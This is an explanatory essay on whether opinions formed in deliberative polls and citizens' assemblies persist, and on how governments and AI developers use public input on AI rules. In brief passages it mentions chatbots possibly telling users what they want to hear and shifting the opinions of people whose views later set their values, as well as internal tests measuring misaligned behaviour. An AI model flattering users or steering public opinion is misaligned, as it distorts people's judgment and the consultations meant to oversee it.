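Whether reversion matters depends on how a government uses the results of a deliberation. If it wants advice, it can act on what people concluded when they knew most about the subject, even if they later forget why. If it wants to say that the public supports a law, or hopes the public will defend that law against its opponents, a judgment that disappears within a year is little help. The cause of the reversion also matters, because people may have forgotten an argument that is still sound, or abandoned it because new evidence refuted it.

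### Deliberation as advice

Fishkin and colleagues wrote that, for a public consultation, it "would not matter crucially" that the policy opinions formed at America in One Room had largely reverted after ten months. In their view, a deliberative poll shows what a small group representing the public thinks while the issues are fresh and after it has engaged with the competing arguments, and a government can take that judgment as a recommendation. They expect people to revert afterwards and do not consider this a failure.

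A jury's verdict similarly stands even after the jurors have forgotten the testimony. But a verdict concerns something that has already happened. A recommendation on whether AI agents may spend money without asking applies to future products, so it can go out of date, which a verdict usually can't.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, presented its November 2025 forum on AI agents as a way to capture informed opinion that can provide "durable steers". If that means participants will keep their opinions, it conflicts with what Fishkin and colleagues found after the Dallas event. The two claims are compatible if "durable" instead means that any well-briefed group would give the same steer, whatever the original participants now think.

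Testing this second kind of durability would take a new sample of people who deliberate, rather than another survey of the original participants. Suppose 70% of the original participants wanted agents to ask before making a payment, and a year later only 50% did. If a new sample then deliberated and also ended at 70%, the forum's advice would still hold even though the original participants' opinions had changed. If the new sample ended at 50%, the advice would probably be out of date. The lab could run this test at its 2026 forum by repeating some of the 2025 questions word for word. With about 500 people in each forum, the two results would have to differ by more than about 6 percentage points to rule out chance.

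### Consent that has to last

Another view is that a law's authority should rest on what people are willing to accept now, because they have to live under it every day. If a judgment reached through deliberation fades within a year, it may give a government a reason to consider a policy, but it cannot serve as the public's continuing consent.

The objection is especially strong for mini-publics, because almost no one subject to the law took part in the deliberation. Suiter, Saude and McNally (2025), in *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy*, note that scholars, including the philosopher Cristina Lafont, dispute the idea that a mini-public is legitimate because it represents society. Deliberation itself creates part of the difficulty, because organisers choose members who resemble the public and then give them information and discussion that the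 public has not had. If members later revert, they resemble the public again but no longer hold the view they recommended.

One result from America in One Room supports this view. Participants' votes in 2020 were more closely tied to their policy opinions that July, after most of the change had faded, than to their opinions at the end of the weekend. They seem to have voted based on the opinions they had returned to. This evidence is only suggestive, because the July survey was also the closest to the election.

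The best reply is that hardly any law has continuing consent in this sense. Elections also record opinion at a single moment. Voters choose a government for several years, and its laws stay in force after many of those voters have changed their minds. The laws remain legitimate because voters can replace the government and a new one can repeal them. A law that began as a mini-public's recommendation can be repealed in the same way.

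This reply works if elected politicians make the decision and defend it as their own, but not if a minister uses the assembly to end the argument by saying that the public has already decided. It also does not cover institutions that voters cannot remove, such as a global assembly or an AI company.

### Is there a public will to find?

In democratic theory, "realists" doubt that ordinary people can govern themselves through reasoned choices. In 1942, the economist Joseph Schumpeter described democracy as a competition for votes in which advertising and manipulation are acceptable. Fishkin and colleagues, who reject this view, quote later realists. Richard Posner called reliance on the public's thoughtful decisions a "pipe dream," and Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels called it a "fairy tale." Realists think that the will of the people is mostly a product of manipulation and party loyalty,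 and that the purpose of democracy is to transfer power peacefully while protecting rights.

Reversion seems to support the realists. People give one answer after a balanced briefing and a different one after they go home to an election campaign. A realist could conclude that people's answers reflect the information they received last, and that whoever writes the briefing determines the answer.

The 2025 forum on AI agents gives some grounds for this suspicion. Its partners included six companies with a commercial interest in the technology. Outside academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, but some of them also answered participants' questions as experts. If these reviewers had overlooked an argument, participants were less likely to hear it from the panel. What participants heard therefore depended heavily on a small group of people,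 though this does not show that the forum was biased.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that voters may reason poorly because of their circumstances rather than their abilities. A single vote rarely decides the outcome, so people have little incentive to study policy, and much of the information they get is one-sided. They may reason much better when they have time, balanced information and people to disagree with. In Dallas, participants moved right on the economy and left on immigration, so it seems unlikely that the organisers were pushing them toward one party.

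That is good evidence against crude steering but weaker evidence against subtler influence, since organisers also choose the proposals to discuss and the arguments in the briefing. Two teams with opposing views on AI regulation could test for such influence by each running a deliberative poll on the same question, with its own briefing and experts but the same rules on balance. If both samples reached similar conclusions, the organisers' influence would be small.

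Realists also cannot use reversion to show that deliberation gave the wrong answer. If opinions only reflect the latest messages, the opinions people return to are no more authentic than those they held when deliberation ended. A government still has to decide, and it has some reason to prefer opinions people formed after hearing both sides.

### Why the reversion happened

Suppose an assembly recommends that independent experts test AI models before release, and a year later many of its members no longer support the idea.

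If participants' opinions reverted only because they forgot the arguments, their recommendation is as sound as before. The government can still act on it, provided somebody wrote down the reasons. A citizens' assembly has an advantage here because its written recommendations can include them. But the government should not tell parliament that the public is demanding tests.

If panel members changed their minds after an industry campaign against testing, their earlier opinion is probably the better guide, because they formed it after hearing both sides. But officials could abuse this argument by calling any successful opposition campaign one-sided. The campaign may have raised a real drawback that the briefing left out, such as delays that hurt small companies more than large ones. A fair way to find out is to present the campaign's claims, with replies, to a new panel.

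When people change their minds because of new evidence, however, their later opinion is the considered one. If the tests turn out to miss the most dangerous behaviour, for example, members who withdraw their support have improved their judgment, and a government that kept citing their earlier opinion would be misusing it.

Some members may also have supported the recommendation out of politeness to the organisers. If so, the recommendation overstated what members believed even on the day, and its reasons deserve more weight than the size of its majority.

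Emergencies are a special case, because a government may want a judgment that holds when opinion changes. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are too slow and lack the expertise to diagnose a technical incident. They could instead set limits on emergency action in advance and review afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. An assembly might decide, for example, that officials may shut down a data centre for three days but may not read users' messages. If a frightened public later wants officials to read the messages, the limit is meant to hold. But the emergency could reveal a danger the assembly had not considered, so parliament would need a way to override the limit openly.

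### The people who did not deliberate

Even if every member of an assembly kept their new opinion for life, this alone would barely change public opinion, because 100 members make up only one in 500,000 people in a country of 50 million. Whether a law keeps its support therefore depends much more on whether other people accept the assembly's conclusions than on whether its members continue to.

Suiter and colleagues tested whether reading about an assembly changes minds. In spring 2023, they surveyed 5,556 people in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Some read about a fictitious climate assembly, which had concluded that many of the arguments for delaying climate action were driven by profit, while a control group read nothing. One version described how members of the public had discussed the issue in small groups. Another added that the members had heard from a broad range of scientists,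 and a third that anyone could watch online and send in questions.

Participants rated two statements from 0 to 10 before and after taking part. None of the versions changed agreement that climate policies are harmful. The version that let anyone send in questions reduced agreement with the other statement, that climate policies are ineffective and technology will solve the problem, by about a quarter of a point (0.12 on the researchers' scale of change, which runs from −5 to 5). The p-value was 0.02, but rose to 0.10 after adjusting for the number of comparisons, so the effect may be due to chance.

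Among people who were very sceptical about climate science, the version about small groups had a slightly larger effect on the same statement. These sceptics may have been reassured that people like them had taken part. Suiter and colleagues suggest that organisers say more about how they recruit members.

The experiment made it hard for an assembly to change opinions. Participants read one short text at the end of a survey that took 22 minutes on average, and only 61% passed the attention checks. The imaginary assembly's conclusion was also about the motives for delay, while the survey asked whether climate policies work. A real assembly that explained why it supported a particular law might persuade more people. But the researchers measured opinions immediately, so even the small effect they found might not last.

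Other studies have mixed results. Suiter and colleagues cite a German study in which a citizens' assembly working with an expert panel increased support for climate policy, and other work that found no effect or a backlash. They also cite a finding that more than 40% of Germans had never heard of such assemblies. Heimann and Veri designed a closer test in *Deliberation Beyond the Room*, using real recommendations from a 2025 Swiss mini-public with arguments for and against. They vary whether readers think the recommendations came from the mini-public or from parliament, and whether a large or small majority supported them. The comparison with parliament matters because people may be responding to the proposal regardless of who made it.

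Another way to close the gap is to have far more people deliberate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools can extend consultations to tens of thousands of participants while keeping discussion in small groups. Stanford's online platform has handled up to 1,000 people at once, in 104 groups. Reaching even 1% of American adults would take about 270,000 groups of ten. Adding participants would also not make their opinions last longer. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a national holiday for deliberation during a presidential campaign, which would let people vote before the effects faded. A parliament could do the same on a smaller scale by scheduling an assembly shortly before it votes on a bill.

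### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Some proposals would make deliberation on AI international. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI said that development of the most advanced AI should slow down. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, argue in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that companies and countries keep racing because each doubts that the others will slow down. They propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and governments.

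Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so they will cooperate if they trust one another. Landemore and Tang think trust between AI developers requires independent checks on what each is doing and a witness they all find credible.

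A hypothetical example shows why fading opinions would matter for policy. Suppose two countries each gain 4 points if both slow down. A country that races gains 2 points whatever the other does, and one that slows down alone gains nothing. Slowing down has the higher expected payoff only if the other country is more than 50% likely to slow down too. If each country puts that chance at 60%, both slow down. If they expect public support for the slowdown to fade, and this lowers their estimates to 40%, their goals stay the same but both race.

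A single global assembly would therefore give little assurance, because a government that wanted to race to develop AI could say that public opinion had changed since. A series of assemblies with new members would be harder to dismiss if each reached the same conclusion. If the assemblies contradicted one another, they could reduce trust between countries, so the proposal depends on whether deliberation about AI gives repeatable results.

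Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, allows for changes of mind more directly. Her plan has three stages:

1. Chatbots consult huge numbers of people and produce a draft set of principles for AI within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their conclusions to a global assembly that could "ratify, amend or supersede" the earlier results.

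The final text would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. The lack of legal force makes reversion less damaging, since no one would be bound by an outdated answer, but it also lets governments and companies ignore the text.

Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that many early democratic constitutions excluded women and were improved later. She also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that the values AI models express are often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. A model that summarises millions of comments could shift the result toward those values, a risk similar to the one realists see in organisers. Human discussion in the later stages could correct some of this if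 participants can see what the summary left out.

### Standing assemblies and repeated consultation

A permanent citizens' assembly could revisit its advice without starting again each time. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for the UK government to set one up on AI and society. The proposal came from a one-day event in spring 2026 with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, academia, civil society and the wider public. The event shows that people with a stake in AI policy like the idea, but the participants were not a random sample, so it doesn't show whether the British public as a whole agrees.

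A permanent assembly in Milan has followed the city's climate plan since 2022 and will continue until 2030. The main choice for a similar assembly on AI would be how often to replace its members. People who serve for years gain knowledge but become less like the public they represent. Replacing half of them each year would keep some of that knowledge and let newcomers check earlier conclusions. But with 50 newcomers, the margin of error on a percentage would be about 14 points, so only large disagreements with those conclusions would be informative.

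Speed is another argument for permanent assemblies. DemocracyNext estimates that a new assembly takes about four months to set up. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a post that favours governing AI through randomly selected panels, argues that such panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with the technology. But members who return after a year will have forgotten part of what they learned and would need a new briefing. They may also feel bound to defend their earlier recommendation, so reconvening them is a poor way to test whether it still holds.

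Engaged California, a state programme, invited every California resident to answer questions about AI and work between 7 May and 2 July 2026, then held small-group discussions. According to the programme's *What we heard*, more than 2,700 people took part, or about one resident in 14,000. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The state says the recommendations will help guide its policy decisions.

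The programme may continue, as the California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), a bill amended in April, would write it into state law from January 2027 and give the legislature a part in choosing topics. Regular rounds would help the state hear about new problems, such as a harm that did not exist when lawmakers wrote the rules, but they would measure reversion poorly because people choose whether to take part in the open stage. Jeffery Marino, who directs the state's Office of Data and Innovation, told Government Technology that the quality of the results depends on how well the state makes people aware of the chance to take part. If support for accountability fell between two rounds, the cause might be a change in opinion or a change in who answered. To tell which, the state would have to invite a random sample to each round and survey some of the same people again.

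### Laws with review dates

Legislators can also write laws that allow for changes in public opinion. A review clause requires them to reconsider a law by a certain date, but leaves it in force unless they change it. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless they renew it.

The choice between a sunset clause and a review clause matters if public support fades. Under a sunset clause, supporters have to win the argument again, perhaps after most people have forgotten it, while a well-funded opponent only has to delay the vote. Under a review clause, opponents have to win a majority for change. A sunset clause therefore suits powers that could be dangerous if they last longer than needed, such as an emergency power to shut down AI systems. A review clause suits protections that the public would probably support again if reminded why they exist.

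Neither clause guarantees that a law will last until the review. Colorado's legislators replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before it took effect. But with a fixed date, organisers would know when to hold the next deliberation. They could recruit a new sample a few months beforehand, repeat the original questions and add a briefing on what has happened since. Legislators would then know what informed people think of how the law has worked, in time for the review.

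## How should AI developers use public input that may not last?

AI developers can rewrite a model's instructions far faster than a legislature can amend a law, so they should find it easier to keep up with changing opinion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have published accounts of consulting the public, but none of these accounts describes asking the same people again months later. Until developers do this, they can most safely rely on public input for decisions that would be the same even if the opinions didn't last.

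### How votes become model behaviour

Public input reaches a model in stages. People write or rate principles, researchers combine the answers, and the result goes into a written specification or the training data. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that gathers public input on AI. They recruited 1,002 American adults and screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without that filter had produced poor data.

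Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything off the subject, which left 275. Software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

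*Group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees*

Multiplying the groups' levels of support prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723, which the researchers set so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. With 81% support in the second group, the statement would have passed. The median score was 0.70, so many statements probably fell close to the cut-off, and a small change of opinion could have altered the list.

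The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In training, a model compared pairs of responses against these principles, and the preferred responses guided what it learned. Huang and colleagues trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the second model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and did about equally well at language and mathematics.

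Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles. Their participants also voted without a balanced briefing, so the votes are more like ordinary poll answers than considered judgments.

### Support that rose within one session

OpenAI tried several ways of gathering public input in 2023. It worked with CIP on "alignment assemblies", as OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* calls them. The first assembly ranked the AI risks that most concerned Americans. OpenAI also ran a programme on democratic inputs to AI, in which one team developed a way to write policies for chatbots in two weeks.

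Konya, Schirch and colleagues tested this method on medical advice, vaccine information and wars in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). For each subject, 250 to 300 Americans learned about the issue online, wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the answers with the broadest support into draft rules. Experts revised the rules, a second group of the same size commented on them, and about 1,000 more people voted on the final version. Overall support was 75% for the rules on medical advice, 78% for those on vaccines and 81% for those on wars.

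The team also checked whether taking part changed people's views. In the final round, participants said whether they supported the policy, evaluated each clause and then said again whether they supported the policy. Support rose every time. In the earlier rounds, participants became more likely to say that the public has useful insights into how AI should answer difficult questions.

These increases occurred within a single session, and Konya and colleagues report no later survey. Some people may have understood the policy better after reading it clause by clause, while others may have found it awkward to reject a policy after approving most of its parts. Asking them about the whole policy again a month later, without first going through the clauses, would help separate these explanations.

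### How developers consult people now

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several difficult prompts and explained their choices. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with the model most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

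The true level of agreement may be higher, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. Suppose OpenAI's participants departed from their usual answer 10% of the time, which is within the range Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney study. If each comparison was between two responses, 80% measured agreement would mean that participants' usual preferences matched the Model Spec in about 88% of cases.

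Researchers and an AI model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants and that its methods do not capture how principles shift over time.

OpenAI now regularly changes its Model Spec in response to public feedback, as well as internal testing, new safety policies and new products. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. The document contains hard rules and defaults, and users can override only the defaults. OpenAI said in 2025 that public input was less likely to change the higher-level rules. An outdated opinion can therefore do less damage, since users can change a default they dislike, but the public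 also has less influence over the rules that bind everyone.

Anthropic now relies more on experts. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values the company wants its Claude models to have and thank external reviewers for their feedback. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions might inform the constitution.

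These groups are not a representative sample, but they can supply ideas for researchers to test. After a session about the role of mentors in moral development, Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several internal tests, though Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder rather than from pausing to reflect. The tool would be just as useful if the scholars changed their views next year. A rule that a company adopts because 80% of people voted for it is more exposed to a change of opinion.

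### Has anyone asked the same people again?

The closest thing to a follow-up is *PRISM-X* (2026), which returned to people who had written instructions for an AI model in 2023. About 22 months later, it showed 530 of them what they had written, and 488 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. Participants could then edit the text, and changed it by an average of 57 characters, or roughly ten words.

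That is encouraging, but approving an old answer is easier than giving the same answer again without seeing it. Asking people to write new instructions first would have been a stricter test. Also, no one had tried to change these people's minds in 2023, so the result shows how stable their stated principles were, not how much of a persuasive effect lasted.

Two results from American participants in Meta's forums, one from 2023 on AI's impact and one from 2025 on AI glasses, show how much the missing follow-ups could matter. The table's last two columns show where opinion would settle if 14% or half of each change lasted.

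| | Before | Right after | If 14% lasts | If half lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact (393 people) | 49.8% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 52.1% |
| Oppose glasses that decide when to record (319 people) | 55% | 73% | 58% | 64% |

Nobody has measured either retention share for opinions about AI. The 14% comes from the longest chatbot study of British policy, and the half comes from the American poll on voting rules. The calculation also assumes that the forum caused all of each change, although neither figure subtracts a control group's change.

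In the first row, the sampling error is about 5 percentage points, so a survey of 393 people could not distinguish 50.4% from 52.1%, or either from the original figure. Surveying the same people again might not solve the problem. If about 27% of them switched answers within four months, as seems to have happened on regulation in Annenberg's panel, the margin of error for the average change would still be about 5 points.

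A developer should therefore not base a decision on whether the first figure is above or below half. The result for glasses is more useful because opponents outnumber supporters in every column. A company that switched automatic recording off by default would follow the more common opinion whether or not the forum's effect lasted. The size of the majority would matter only if the company had to weigh it against something else, such as the feature's value to people with poor memories.

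### When chatbots influence the people who set their values

Consulting the public about chatbots is partly circular, because chatbots can change people's policy opinions and moral judgments. A company may train a model to reflect public opinion, and the model may then influence the people the company consults next.

Suppose the public's average support for a rule is 40 out of 100, and a company's chatbot argues for 60. If conversations move people a tenth of the way toward the chatbot's position, the average rises to 42. If the company then consulted the public, it would treat those 2 points as what people want, even though its own chatbot had produced them. If only 14% of the effect lasted until the consultation, the average would be 40.3, so fading would remove most of the distortion. But daily conversations might keep renewing the effect.

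AI also plays a part in the consultations themselves. Konya and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft rules, an OpenAI model interpreted the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among the constitution's contributors. Many people seem to welcome some such help. In CIP's survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, about half said they would most like to make community decisions with an AI helping them understand the issues, while only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. The participants were mostly young internet users, so these figures do not represent the world's population.

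One response to the circularity is to test whether chatbots move people in the same direction as balanced deliberation does. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including Meta's 2023 forum. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models about either related proposals or travel, for about ten minutes. They asked the models to discuss the proposals but did not tell them to persuade anyone.

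Proposals that had gained support in a deliberative poll also tended to gain support after people talked to a chatbot. The association was statistically significant for questions about chatbots (p = 0.01) and about American politics (p = 0.02). It did not appear among people who had chatted about travel, so answering the same questions twice cannot explain it. The six models had similar effects, although participants found some much more enjoyable and convincing than others.

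Chatbots did not reproduce every effect of deliberation. In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but hardly changed after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than people with opposing views do, though they did not test this.

The benchmark rests on the assumption that deliberation is a legitimate way to change someone's mind, so a chatbot's influence seems more desirable when it moves people in the same direction as deliberation did. That assumption is less secure if the changes soon fade. One of the four polls was the 2019 weekend in Dallas, whose average effect had largely disappeared ten months later. A chatbot that matched the results from that weekend would move people toward views that many participants no longer held.

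As with advice to governments, a change in opinion that fades matters less if participants forgot good arguments than if they had been trying to please the organisers. Hewitt and colleagues also argue that deliberation respects people's autonomy because participants change their minds for reasons they endorse. That argument is weaker if participants later think about those reasons and reject them.

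Researchers could test this with existing data. Stanford's lab surveyed participants again after the Dallas event and after its poll on voting rules, so the benchmark could use the changes measured in those later surveys instead of the immediate ones. If chatbots matched only the immediate changes, they might be reproducing the temporary effects of deliberation. But there seems to be no later survey for the 2023 forum, which supplied about half the benchmark's proposals, including all of those about AI.

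Hewitt and colleagues warn that old polls can become invalid as facts and attitudes change, especially on AI. They left out immigration proposals for this reason. They also advise against training models to score well on the benchmark, since a chatbot might sometimes give people better information than a deliberative poll did.

### What developers could do about changing opinions

The most direct remedy is to survey participants again later, which need not cost much. Konya and colleagues spent $9,500 to $12,000 per policy to recruit 1,500 to 1,600 people, or about $6 to $8 a person. At that price, asking 1,000 people a few more questions would cost less than $10,000, and adding a control group of the same size would double the cost. The main difficulty is keeping in touch with participants, which developers have to arrange before the first survey ends.

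A follow-up would show whether opinions had changed, but not how the company should respond. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that keeping AI aligned may require consulting affected people periodically, for example through votes, and updating models accordingly. Each new vote would reflect current opinion, but without another briefing it would replace considered judgments with ordinary poll answers. A developer could avoid this by briefing a new sample each time.

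Developers could also use only principles that people support however the question is worded. Researchers could show different wordings of a principle to random groups and drop it if support depended on the wording. This would remove many answers people made up on the spot. In the Anthropic experiment, participants never voted on the final, reworded instructions, so even a small test of the new wording would have been useful.

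But an opinion that survives a change of wording may still change within a few months. The filter would also favour principles too vague to settle anything. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to be honest, but OpenAI points out that "be honest" does not specify what a model should do when honesty conflicts with warmth. Huang and colleagues likewise left such conflicts for the model to resolve, although public guidance would help most in those cases.

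Recording people's reasons makes it easier to interpret a later change in their views. Suppose participants want an AI agent to ask before it makes a payment. If their reason is that agents make too many mistakes, the rule may become unnecessary once agents are reliable. If they want control over their own money, that reason would still apply. Developers cannot tell from a vote alone which reason people had. Keswani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their kidney study, where observing people's choices did not show why those choices had changed. They recommend asking people for their reasons and for feedback on what the AI should aim to do.

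At OpenAI, for example, a researcher inferred from participants' comments on one conversation that they wanted the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. Staff can also check later whether the facts in a written explanation are still true.

An expiry date would force a developer to reconsider a result before it became too old. Huang and colleagues discarded the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do so. An agent with an email account can, so the question now needs an answer. The public seems to accept the need for updates. In the study by Konya and colleagues, 74% supported a clause requiring regular revision of the rules on medical advice.

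As with laws, a protective rule should stay in force until the review is complete. Otherwise, a company could remove it by failing to organise another consultation. OpenAI wants the Model Spec to be open to revision without becoming "an unstable moving target", which is a reason to review hard rules on a fixed schedule rather than after every poll.

Developers do not need a lasting public answer to questions that each user can decide for themselves. At the 2025 forum on AI agents, participants wanted agents to adapt to their culture. According to Meta, they preferred to tell the agent what they wanted rather than have it infer this from their location or language. A user who changes their mind can change the setting. Individual settings do not work for rules that protect other people, such as those on surveillance or weapons.

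Developers can record reasons and set a review date in every consultation, since both take little effort. Follow-up surveys are most valuable for rules that users cannot override and on which opinion changed a lot during the event, because these rules are the most likely to rest on a temporary majority.

### Should companies run the consultations?

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews projects based on deliberative democracy that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned. Critics object that a company chooses the questions and can ignore the answers. Two people interviewed at commercial AI labs for *Going public* (2023) raised the danger of "participation washing", or consulting people for show. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. That is one person's account, but any company with a product to launch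 might feel the same pressure.

Others doubt that consultation gives the public any real authority. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, argues that Claude's constitution leaves the final decision with Anthropic. It adds that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. An article in Lawfare asks whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any power to amend it.

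Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, extends the criticism to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a safety body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up. The companies say they modelled it on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin argues that brokers' self-regulation works only because a government agency oversees it, and that no government agency oversees the new body.

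Supporters of company consultations answer that the alternative may be no consultation at all. In *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, CIP says it joined the 2025 forum because companies are already releasing agents, and so are already deciding how much freedom to give them. One reader replied that users do not trust these companies in the first place. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues more generally that a representative group with access to experts can make decisions democratically legitimate, even when the effects cross national borders, and cites Meta's early pilots as an example.

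A representative sample answers the complaint that a company heard only from people it liked, but not the complaint about power, because the company can still discard the result. Landemore and Tang's proposal for an assembly independent of both AI companies and governments would keep companies from controlling which questions are asked, though companies would still have to agree to act on the answers. Publishing participants' responses, as OpenAI did, also helps because outsiders can check whether the company's changes to its Model Spec reflect them.

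When opinions fade after a public forum, developers have another way to choose the answer they want. A developer can cite the original result for years if it likes it, or run a follow-up and announce that the public has changed its mind. To prevent this, it could publish its plans before the first survey, including the date of the follow-up, the exact questions and what it will do if support falls. An outside organisation could hold the participants' contact details and run the second survey, so that the developer could not cancel it or withhold the results.
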